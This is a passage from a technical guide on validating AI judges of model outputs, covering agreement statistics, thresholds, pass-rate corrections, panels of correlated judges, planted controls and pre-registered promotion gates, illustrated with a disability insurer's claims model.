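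Labelling often exposes gaps in the rubric, such as leaving unclear whether two unpaid mornings at a family business count as work. Staff should fix these gaps and then freeze the rubric before the final test. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist for documenting judges, which includes whether the evaluators changed their criteria after tuning the judge and why they stopped tuning. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether high agreement came from a good judge or from rewriting its prompt until it matched the labels.

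In the AGO protocol, a validation result applies only to one judge model with one rubric and one threshold. Providers can change a hosted model without notice, so any new version of the judge requires a new validation.

### How closely the experts agree

Under the AGO protocol, evaluators report the agreement between the two experts as a ceiling for the judge. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which classifies how models respond when users disagree with them, the judge and an expert had a kappa of 0.52 on one question, nearly as high as the 0.54 between two experts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports higher agreement, using five experts. On whether an answer was valid, the judge's kappa was 0.82, at the bottom of the experts' range of 0.82 to 0.91.

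A judge that agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another isn't necessarily good enough. A kappa of 0.54 between experts suggests that the question is hard or the rubric is vague, and a judge with the same kappa against the experts has the same problem. The judge may also make mistakes that the experts don't, such as missing most of the false statements about dates.

A judge can exceed this ceiling by agreeing with the experts more often than they agree with each other. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors will agree on 82% of cases (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). A perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%.

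### Choosing a threshold

Many judges return a score, and the insurer has to decide which scores should send a decision to a specialist. In an example from Husain and Saha, a decision model gives every faulty output a 0.40 probability of failure and every good one 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the usual default of 0.50 would catch none of the faulty ones.

In practice, the scores of good and bad outputs overlap, so catching more bad decisions means raising more false alarms. Engineers describe this trade-off in terms of precision (the share of flagged outputs that are bad) and recall (the share of bad outputs that the judge flags). When the judge looks for bad outputs, recall is the same as specificity as used here. Husain and Saha tune their thresholds to give precision and recall equal weight, though they say the right balance depends on the use. A lower bar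 for flagging payments makes sense for the insurer, because a specialist's review costs $800 and a wrongful payment costs $10,000. At those costs, it is worth reviewing up to 12 flagged payments to catch one bad one.

A threshold that works best on one set of cases will usually do a little worse on new ones. Husain and Saha therefore recommend five-fold cross-validation. Staff divide the labelled cases into five groups, choose the threshold using four of them and measure the results on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been the test group once. If the insurer has enough labels, it can also set aside some cases for a final test.

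### The same judge in twelve subjects

The insurer can compare judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, before choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable output gets a better score than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a judge gives three acceptable decisions quality scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unacceptable ones 0.7 and 0.3. The acceptable decision scores higher in five of the six acceptable-unacceptable pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

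*AGO AI Quality Gate* used AUROC to test two judges on RAGBench, a public collection of questions, retrieved documents and answers. Both judges scored how well the documents supported the answer in the same 1,200 cases, 100 from each of 12 datasets. The cheaper judge, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUROC of 0.603 (95% interval 0.570 to 0.634), and GPT-4o had 0.783 (0.756 to 0.807).

The cheap judge never returned a malformed answer and its explanations were plausible, so nothing in its replies revealed how weak it was. Changing the threshold didn't help. In an earlier pilot with 300 cases, the interval for its AUROC ran from 0.495 to 0.631, so the team couldn't yet tell whether it was better than guessing.

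GPT-4o's results varied widely between datasets. The last column below shows the correlation between its pass-or-fail verdicts and the labels at AGO's usual threshold of 0.8. Zero means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

| Dataset | AUROC | Correlation at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 0.883 | 0.572 |
| MS MARCO | 0.859 | 0.618 |
| DelucionQA | 0.800 | 0.166 |
| eManual | 0.630 | 0.040 |
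| CUAD (legal contracts) | 0.620 | 0.199 |

GPT-4o ranked answers well on DelucionQA, but its verdicts at the standard threshold reflected little of that ability. On eManual, its verdicts at that threshold were almost useless. With 100 cases per dataset, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 to 0.11, so chance explains some of the variation, but probably not the whole gap between legal contracts and ExpertQA. So an insurer can't assume that a judge validated on dental claims will work on disability claims.

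Both judges are old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The labels are a bigger weakness, because they came from language models calibrated against human labels. The test therefore partly measures whether one model agrees with another. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake as the labelling models, the test will count it as a correct verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own data, where human experts scored 15 of 54 items and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39.

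### Correcting the pass rate

Once the insurer knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the judge's pass rate to the true one. The judge accepts some decisions correctly and others by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

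true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60, and accepts 88% of 10,000 decisions. The corrected rate is 0.48 / 0.58, or 82.8%. Without the correction, the insurer would have thought 12% of decisions were unacceptable, when the real figure is about 17%.

The direction of the error depends on the true rate. This judge makes a model look better than it is when fewer than about 95% of the model's decisions are acceptable, and worse when more are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They found that the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate where the two kinds of error cancelled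 out.

Their own interval also accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the insurer's experts labelled a random sample of 290 decisions. They found 240 acceptable, of which the judge accepted 235, and 50 unacceptable, of which the judge rejected 30. The raw pass rate of 88% has a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, because it comes from 10,000 decisions. A simple version of their formula gives the corrected rate a margin of 4.9 points, almost all of it because the judge's error rates are estimated from just 290 labels.

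The experts' labels alone would have given a slightly more precise estimate than combining them with the judge's scores on 10,000 decisions. The experts accepted 240 of 290 decisions, which is also 82.8%, with a margin of 4.3 points.

This is a common result. By Lee and colleagues' formula, when half the outputs are acceptable, a judge that recognises acceptable and unacceptable outputs equally well must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat expert labels alone. When 90% are acceptable, the judge must be right about 93% of the time. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

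The main advantage of the correction is that, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the insurer can apply them to next month's decisions without paying for new labels. The reference set can also contain a larger share of unacceptable decisions than the new batch, because the formula doesn't require the two to have the same mix. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten acceptable and ten unacceptable cases, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest. For the insurer's judge, unacceptable decisions would make up about 38% of the reference set under their rule.

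With too few labels, the correction can give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the estimate of specificity for one film catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used more labels. Its judge, which decided whether two reviewers' comments were similar, was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The correction still assumed that those rates held across 65,704 pairs.

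More labels don't remove the assumption that the judge behaves the same way on the labelled cases as on the cases researchers want to measure. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two experimental conditions and got an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. A larger set of labelled cases would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have depended on that assumption. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly relaxes it by letting the judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs.

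### Comparing two models

The assumption is most dangerous when the insurer compares an old model with a new one. Suppose the new model writes more persuasive explanations, so the judge catches fewer of its bad decisions:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 85% | 82% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Judged acceptable | 89.3% | 91.2% |
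| Corrected with the old model's specificity | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 85.0% | 82.0% |

The new model is three points worse than the old one but appears about two points better. Correcting both rates with the old model's figures makes the new model appear more than three points better. The correction gives the right answer only if it uses separate figures for each model.

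If the judge had been equally accurate on both models, the true three-point gap would have shrunk to 1.7 points, but the better model would still have come first. Schultzberg (2026) shows in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a small difference in a judge's accuracy between two versions can make a modest improvement look like a decline. In his example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version, and 65% of the new version's outputs are acceptable. If the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on the new version, a real gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25. Judging more outputs reduces the random error in this estimate but does not remove the bias.

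Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points (−17.3 to −7.9) |
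| Correction with shared figures | −33.0 points (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate figures | −0.2 points (−63.5 to +52.8) |

The first two methods favor the wrong model with high confidence, and the third is inconclusive. The reason is the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For Mistral Large it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by 0.09 greatly magnifies any error.

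Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each model, along with the difference between the two. A clear difference means the models can't share one set of figures, but a shared set can still be wrong when no clear difference appears. On mathematics questions, where Gemma led by only 0.3 points, the intervals for the difference included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 behind with the other.

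The check also requires many expert labels. To have a good chance of noticing that specificity had fallen from 60% to 40%, the insurer would need nearly 100 unacceptable decisions from each model, which means labeling more than 500 randomly chosen decisions per model. AGO's rule calls for revalidation when the judge changes, but an insurer also needs new labels when the model being judged changes.

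### Combining expert labels with the judge's verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge in a different way. It starts with the judge's pass rate on a large batch, then adds the average difference between the experts' labels and the judge's verdicts on a small random sample from the same batch:

estimate = judge's rate on the batch + (experts' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample).

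Suppose the judge accepts 88% of 10,000 decisions. In a random sample of 400, the experts accept 324 (81%) and the judge accepts 346 (86.5%). The estimated share of all 10,000 that the experts would accept is 88 + (81 − 86.5), or 82.5%. The judge's lower acceptance rate on the sample suggests that those 400 decisions were slightly worse than average, so the estimate is higher than the experts' 81%.

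If the judge and the experts disagree on 36 of the 400, the margin of error is about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the experts' labels alone. Without the judge, the insurer would need about 675 expert labels to get the same precision. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative, so a poor judge does little harm.

Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, prediction-powered inference doesn't require the judge to be equally accurate on different models, because each model gets its own labelled sample. But that sample has to represent the batch. If staff deliberately raised the share of unacceptable decisions in the reference set to 30%, the estimate would be biased unless they reweighted the set. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, prediction-powered inference became biased when the labelled cases had a different pass rate from the new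 ones, while the Rogan–Gladen correction did not. However, the simulations kept the judge's accuracy constant, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

In that test, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. Gemma was the better model, but its actual lead was much smaller. For an insurer comparing two models, a random sample from each is the safer design, though Fiedler warns against relying on any method when the judge is this poor.

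### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much expert labelling a judge can save. If the judge is right no more often than the model it judges, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that adding a judge makes each expert label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses a random sample of labels. The second step shows that if the judge's rate of agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are acceptable, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so each label is worth at most two.

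The limit is so low because the judge's mistakes can outnumber the bad decisions that the insurer is trying to count. This happens, for example, if a model makes five bad decisions in every 100 and the judge gets six of those 100 verdicts wrong.

The limit of two doesn't apply to the insurer's judge, because it agreed with the experts on 91% of the sample, while only 81% of the model's decisions were acceptable. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in theory make each label worth four, but the formula gives this judge only about 1.9 because it accepts so many bad decisions.

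Dorner and colleagues found similar results in practice. The gain stayed below two on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

The limit has exceptions. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as confirming that a quoted sentence appears in a file. A specialised judge trained on plenty of labelled data may also be more accurate than the model on a narrow task. The proof concerns estimates of an overall rate, so a judge that can't replace many labels may still be a cheap way to choose which claims a specialist should read first.

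Dorner and colleagues also show why a high agreement rate is poor evidence that a judge can rank models. A judge that agrees with the experts 90% of the time can overstate or understate a model's pass rate by up to 10 percentage points, so in the worst case it could misrank two models whose true pass rates are almost 20 points apart.

### When experts disagree for good reasons

All these corrections treat the experts' labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues say so, and assume that the experts either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. The assumption works when one expert has overlooked the physiotherapist's note, because the other can point to it. It works less well when both have read the same file and one gives more weight to the claimant's account of his pain.

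*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that this second kind of disagreement is part of what evaluators should study, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase real differences between annotators. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not. The choice of experts can therefore change the result. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on executives' decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers.

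The rule for combining experts' labels can change the pass rate by more than the margin of error. Suppose one specialist rejects 14 of 100 decisions and another rejects 22, including 11 that the first also rejected. The pass rate is 89% if a decision fails only when both reject it, the strict rule *Tiny Moves* used for counting errors, and 75% if one rejection is enough. Labelling more decisions would narrow the interval around each figure but wouldn't close the gap between them.

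The insurer should therefore keep each specialist's original labels and compare the judge with each specialist separately. If the judge agrees closely with the lenient specialist and poorly with the strict one, its scores reflect the lenient standard, which the insurer may never have chosen. Dropping the 14 contested decisions from the test would hide this and make the judge look more accurate. Someone with authority over claims has to decide which standard applies, or whether the model should refer such claims to a specialist.

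## Screening a judge when no correct answers exist

Specialists who disagree about a disability claim can at least discuss the evidence in the file, but for some decisions they have much less evidence. For example, the insurer might also want its model to recommend which claimants should get a one-off settlement instead of monthly payments. Whether a settlement is good value depends on how long the claimant stays ill, which no specialist knows when the insurer makes the offer. In other cases, experts could grade the outputs, but nobody has asked them to yet.

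Without correct answers, an evaluator can still check whether several judges agree and whether their rankings stay the same when the judge changes. The evaluator can also use planted controls, which are outputs deliberately made good or bad. A judge that fails these checks is unfit for use, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it is accurate.

### Judging investment decisions before the returns

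Chang and colleagues designed ValueBlindBench for investment decisions whose returns are still unknown. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) traded cryptocurrencies in a simulation. In each decision cycle, a model received 60 one-minute price records, its current holdings and a set of limits, then chose its trades and wrote a rationale. Each model completed 250 cycles across five market periods, 1,000 in total. All except Qwen3-235B then acted as judges and scored every rationale from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

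The researchers fixed their thresholds before scoring so that they couldn't choose ones that the results happened to pass. They could report a ranking if the weighted kappa, averaged over the three pairs of judges, was at least 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.4 they could report only that the judges had trouble agreeing, and below 0.2 they had to stop. However, 0.4 is not a demanding threshold. In the earlier example, two raters had a kappa of 0.44 even though one failed only half of the decisions that the other failed.

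The overall kappa was 0.72, but agreement varied greatly between the criteria:

| Criterion | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Coherence of the action | 0.94 |
| Alignment with risk | 0.88 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 0.79 |
| Size of positions | 0.76 |
| Use of information | 0.60 |
| Awareness of constraints | 0.20 |

The last criterion covers limits on cash, borrowing and exposure, which a fund must get right. Agreement on this criterion was barely above the lowest category, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.23. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that agreement differed by criterion.

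Vague wording was probably part of the problem. Chang and colleagues rewrote the rubric for this criterion so that the top score required explicit arithmetic on cash, positions and borrowing. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 rationales, the average score fell by 0.42 points and Qwen replaced Claude in first place on that criterion. Only one judge used the new wording, so the test doesn't show whether the change would make judges agree more.

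Claude ranked first overall with each judge on its own and in all 1,000 random resamples of the data. The other three models' average scores were within 0.03 points of one another, and their order changed when the researchers removed Claude as a judge. They had committed in advance to adding a fourth judge from another developer if this happened. That judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored Qwen 0.04 points above Gemini, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.09, so the researchers reported a tie.

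With a single judge, they would have claimed more differences between the models. They compared each pair of models on each criterion, 36 comparisons in all. With Claude as the only judge, 27 of the differences were statistically significant, but the full panel confirmed only 18 of those.

### Short correct answers and long wrong ones

The researchers also planted 100 rationales. Half were long, confident and wrong. The other half were correct and at most 60 tokens long, cited at least three features of the data, and did not hedge.

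| Type of rationale | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.35 |
| Short and correct | 1.54 |
| Confident and wrong | 1.44 |

The judges scored short, correct rationales almost as low as confident, wrong ones. The researchers would have missed this if they had planted only wrong rationales. The low score for those is reassuring on its own, because it suggests that the judges didn't reward confidence.

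Chang and colleagues' other results contradict their conclusion that the judges heavily penalise rationales below about 60 tokens. 84% of Gemini's ordinary rationales were under 60 tokens, compared with only 3% of GPT-5.5's, yet the two models' average scores differed by less than 0.01 points. If Gemini's short rationales had typically scored 1.54, its average could not have exceeded about 2.1, but the published averages imply it was above 4. Something else about the planted rationales must have lowered their scores. Their lack of hedging could have lowered their marks for handling uncertainty, but that is only one of six equally weighted criteria.

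The insurer can avoid this ambiguity by changing one thing at a time. For example, staff could shorten an ordinary, correct explanation without removing any decisive fact. If the score drops, length is the likely cause.

The study covers one asset class and uses one-minute price data, with no company accounts or long-term forecasts. No human experts scored the rationales, and the researchers did not compare the scores with returns. The paper says that two of the three judges also wrote rationales, but its lists of models show that all three did. Claude still ranked first when the researchers removed it as a judge, so it probably did not rank first simply because it favoured its own rationales, although the other judges could still favour writing similar to their own. Chang and colleagues claim only that Claude's rationales ranked first under this rubric, not that Claude is the best investor.

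### Screening judges for a dental coach

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (October 2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues described a six-stage procedure for narrowing down models and judges before experts spend time on them. They trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training examples and reference answers, and no expert checked them.

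The team trained each coach on three amounts of data and tested each of the six versions on 200 scenarios, which produced 1,200 answers. Five judges scored the answers on seven criteria. Three judges ran on the team's own computers, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were commercial services.

| Stage | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the criteria | Can a rubric define what matters? | The team used seven criteria |
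| 2. Audit the scores | Are any scores missing, off the scale or always the same? | All five judges stayed in, some with corrections |
| 3. Compare the judges | Do local judges agree with the commercial ones about as well as those agree with each other? | Two of three local judges passed |
| 4. Check for bias | Do judges favour related models? | No judge met the team's criterion for bias |
| 5. Test the choice of coach | Does the better coach depend on the judge? | The judges did not clearly separate the coaches |
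| 6. Compare with experts | Do the judges' scores match experts' grades? | Not carried out |

The audit found faults that averages would have hidden. One judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, failed to return 137 of its 8,400 scores, and the same scores were missing when it was rerun. Qwen3.8-27B returned 671 scores that were not on the five-level scale. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer full marks for following instructions in four of the six versions, so those scores couldn't distinguish good answers from bad.

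The team also found that 35 of the Qwen coach's answers had hit the length limit, nearly all because repeated, unrelated or invented text followed the feedback. These answers served as controls, although the team had not planted them. On a scale from 0 to 1, four judges scored them 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than the coach's complete answers. The fifth judge, Granite-4.2-30B, gave them 0.98, compared with 0.99 for complete answers. Granite was also the local judge that failed the third stage.

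Disagreement between judges can help identify answers that need checking, but it doesn't establish which judge is right. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 of 400 answers from the fully trained coaches as containing invented claims, including 39 that none of the other four judges flagged. It may have been too strict or caught errors that the others missed. DeShong and colleagues plan to include these answers in the expert review.

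The third stage sets a low bar because the two commercial judges didn't agree closely with each other. Their rankings of the answers correlated at 0.58 for correctness and only 0.34 for safety. A local judge also passed on a criterion unless the data showed that it agreed less well than the commercial judges did, so a small sample makes passing easier. DeShong and colleagues present the procedure as a way to choose candidates for expert review, not as validation.

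### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

Judges that agree may all be wrong, just as repeated runs of one model can be. Suppose three judges each miss 40 of the 100 bad decisions in a batch. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only about six (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%). If they make the same mistakes, all three will miss the same 40. A panel whose judges make the same mistakes is much worse at catching bad decisions, but its kappa will be higher because its judges agree perfectly on them.

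Judges that share a rubric can make the same mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that counted an AI agent as hallucinating when it was only reporting another agent's error. Three new judges largely reproduced the original results when the researchers scored them the same way. Under a corrected definition, the three judges agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.76 on 10,992 items. The paper notes that this agreement shows reliability but not validity, and the human labels needed to test validity are still pending.

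Models also make the same mistakes even without a shared rubric. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked the mistakes they shared with that model as correct.

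An October 2026 test found even more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much independent evidence a panel provides. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's errors say nothing about another's and 1 if all the judges make exactly the same errors. The number of effective votes from k judges is

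k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If one judge's error has variance σ², the average error of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. For k correlated judges, it is (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

Five judges with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent votes. A hundred would be equivalent to 1.98, and adding more could never raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 2.

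*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Choosing models from different developers helped little, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from two developers.

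All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time. The insurer could therefore use disagreement to help decide which claims a specialist reads first.

Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. It was 0.2 percentage points more accurate on the main task, which is within noise, and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others. But an insurer with no correct answers doesn't know which judge is best, and a panel at least avoids relying entirely on a poor one. A panel can also sometimes outperform all its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together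 they outperformed every individual judge.

More effective votes don't necessarily make a panel more accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was already known:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, each with two prompts | 63% | 3.8 | 60.3% |
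| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The small models' errors overlapped less, but they made far more of them. Ties also counted as errors, which lowered the first panel's result. The three leading models made few errors but shared many of them, so voting improved their accuracy by only about one point. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

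The number of effective votes also depends on what researchers measure. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 judges was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes when the researchers counted right and wrong answers, and 2.3 to 3.8 votes when they measured how closely the panel reproduced the spread of human opinions.

ρ measures the correlation between judges' errors, so an evaluator can't calculate it without some correct answers. The correlation between their verdicts is no substitute, because accurate judges agree mainly because they are right. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small set of trusted examples. Until the insurer has such a set, it could use the range of about 0.2 to 0.6 found in these studies as a rough guide. In that range, three judges are worth between 1.4 and 2.1 independent votes.

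The insurer should also base its margin of error on the number of claims, not the number of verdicts. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 answer pairs from one category and had ten judges evaluate each pair. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated the 1,000 verdicts as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

### What planted errors can and cannot test

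When no correct answers exist, a judge can be tested on errors planted in the material it grades. *EngTrace* (2025) tested judges of engineering solutions by planting 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule, without changing any digits. Each judge saw the altered step and the original separately, and an error counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original. The four judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual errors as errors. They raised no false alarms, so a panel of them could have agreed closely while missing most of the errors.

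Planted errors can also show what information a judge needs. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) compared correct and faulty runs by agents working with electronic health records. Some errors didn't show in the agent's final answer, so judges needed to see what the record system had returned. Showing judges the agent's reasoning helped little, and medically specialised judges weren't necessarily better.

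A judge that does well on planted errors may do worse on real ones, because its error rates can change with the outputs it reads, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also argues. For example, staff may write obvious errors while the model makes subtle ones.

Planted controls test only part of what makes a settlement decision good. Staff could plant a miscalculated payment or an offer to someone whose policy doesn't allow one, but not a wrong forecast of when a claimant will recover, because nobody knows the right forecast.

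### Whether experts are a standard or another instrument

Chang and colleagues regard an expert panel as another measuring instrument that needs the same tests as a panel of models, and they do not treat experts as ground truth for investment decisions. They would compare judges with experts to learn whether the judges share an institution's preferences, not whether the judges are right.

DeShong and colleagues give experts a larger role, arguing that only independent expert grading can show whether a judge's scores track professional judgement. They accept that experts make mistakes, and they aim for a judge that would reliably make the same decisions as trained professionals, which is a more modest standard than correctness.

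Labels can be wrong even when the expert judged the case correctly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a software fault that recorded contracts as compliant although the annotators' comments described violations. In one case, an agent correctly identified missing tax clauses, but the judge followed the faulty label and marked the agent wrong.

Which side is right depends on the question the experts must answer. A dental hygienist can check today whether a coach's advice fits the patient's measurements, but an investor can't yet check whether a trade will make money. A settlement involves both kinds of question. A specialist can verify that the model read the diagnosis and calculated the remaining payments correctly, so those labels should count as a standard. The specialist's estimate of how long the illness will last should not, because it is another forecast.

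A fallible expert can add evidence that another model would not, if the expert's mistakes differ from the models'. Kohli estimates that ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the tasks where nine models provide 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison is biased in people's favor, because the answer key was the majority view of the same group. It still suggests that a specialist would add more to a panel of models than a tenth model would.

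The insurer can also test its specialists by having them score the same planted explanations as the judges, without telling them which are which. If the specialists also rated the short, correct explanations about 1.5 out of 5, the problem would probably lie in the rubric or the planted examples. If they rated them 4 or higher, the insurer would have good reason to distrust the judges.

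## The rule that decides whether a model is promoted

Once the disability insurer has a replay test, a disagreement rate and judge scores corrected against its experts' labels, it still has to decide whether the model may start paying claims. A manager who sees the results before choosing the standard can nearly always find a reason to go ahead. A promotion gate prevents this. It is a rule, fixed in advance, for what evidence a model needs to move to a stage with more authority.

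### Writing the rule before the results arrive

The insurer's gate might have four requirements:

| Evidence | Requirement | If the model falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 100 planted claims on expired policies | No payments | Block the model |
| Wrongful payments in the replay test | Whole 95% interval below 8% | Block, or audit more payments under a plan written beforehand |
| Disagreement rate between two runs | Below 5% | The head of claims reviews the cases |
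| Judge's sensitivity and specificity on this version | Staff have measured both | No decision until they have |

A model meets the second requirement only if the whole interval for its rate of wrongful payments is below the break-even point of 8%. If auditors find 24 wrongful payments among 400, the estimated rate is 6%, but the interval runs from 3.7% to 8.3%, so the model has not yet passed.

The first requirement allows no exceptions, however well the model does elsewhere. If the insurer averaged everything into one score, slightly better explanations could make up for payments on expired policies.

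The last requirement concerns missing evidence, which an average hides. Suppose a judge returns no usable score for 50 of 500 decisions and accepts 440 of the other 450. A report that drops the 50 shows a pass rate of 97.8%, but the true rate could be as low as 88%. The missing scores may also cluster in the longest files, which are often the hardest claims.

### Four outcomes instead of two

*AGO AI Quality Gate* turns these principles into a formal rule. Software checks and a judge produce several measurements for each test case. The evaluators decide beforehand whether a failure on each measurement should block the release, send it to a person or merely appear in the report. The rule then gives one of four outcomes:

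| Outcome | For one test case | For the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A blocking measurement or a critical check failed | At least one case is blocked |
| Not evaluable | No measurements exist | No case has any measurements |
| Manual review | Some other failure that counts | At least one case needs review or has no measurements |
| Promote | Nothing that counts has failed | Every case passes |

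Critical checks cover problems such as leaked personal data, a missing required document or the wrong version of a source. Failing one blocks the release even if somebody has mistakenly set it to "report only". If the judge returns a score clearly off the scale, the system sends the case to a person, so missing evidence can never lead to promotion. A zero would look like a terrible answer, and rounding the score into range could turn an invalid reply into a pass.

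The rule for the whole test is very strict, because a single ordinary failure in 100 cases sends the release to a person. The AGO team intended this because its consultants sign the release decisions and have to be able to defend them.

If nearly every test ends in manual review, the reviewer's judgement, rather than the written rule, decides whether the model is promoted. The insurer should therefore name the reviewer before the test and choose someone who did not build the system or negotiate the contract with its vendor. It should also state in the written rule which failures the reviewer may accept, and require the reviewer to record a reason for accepting each one.

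### Comparing a new version with the old one

When a vendor updates its model, the insurer needs to know whether the new version is worse. AGO calculates the "regression risk", the probability that the new version's true pass rate is lower than the old one's by more than a chosen margin:

ρ = P(new rate < old rate − margin).

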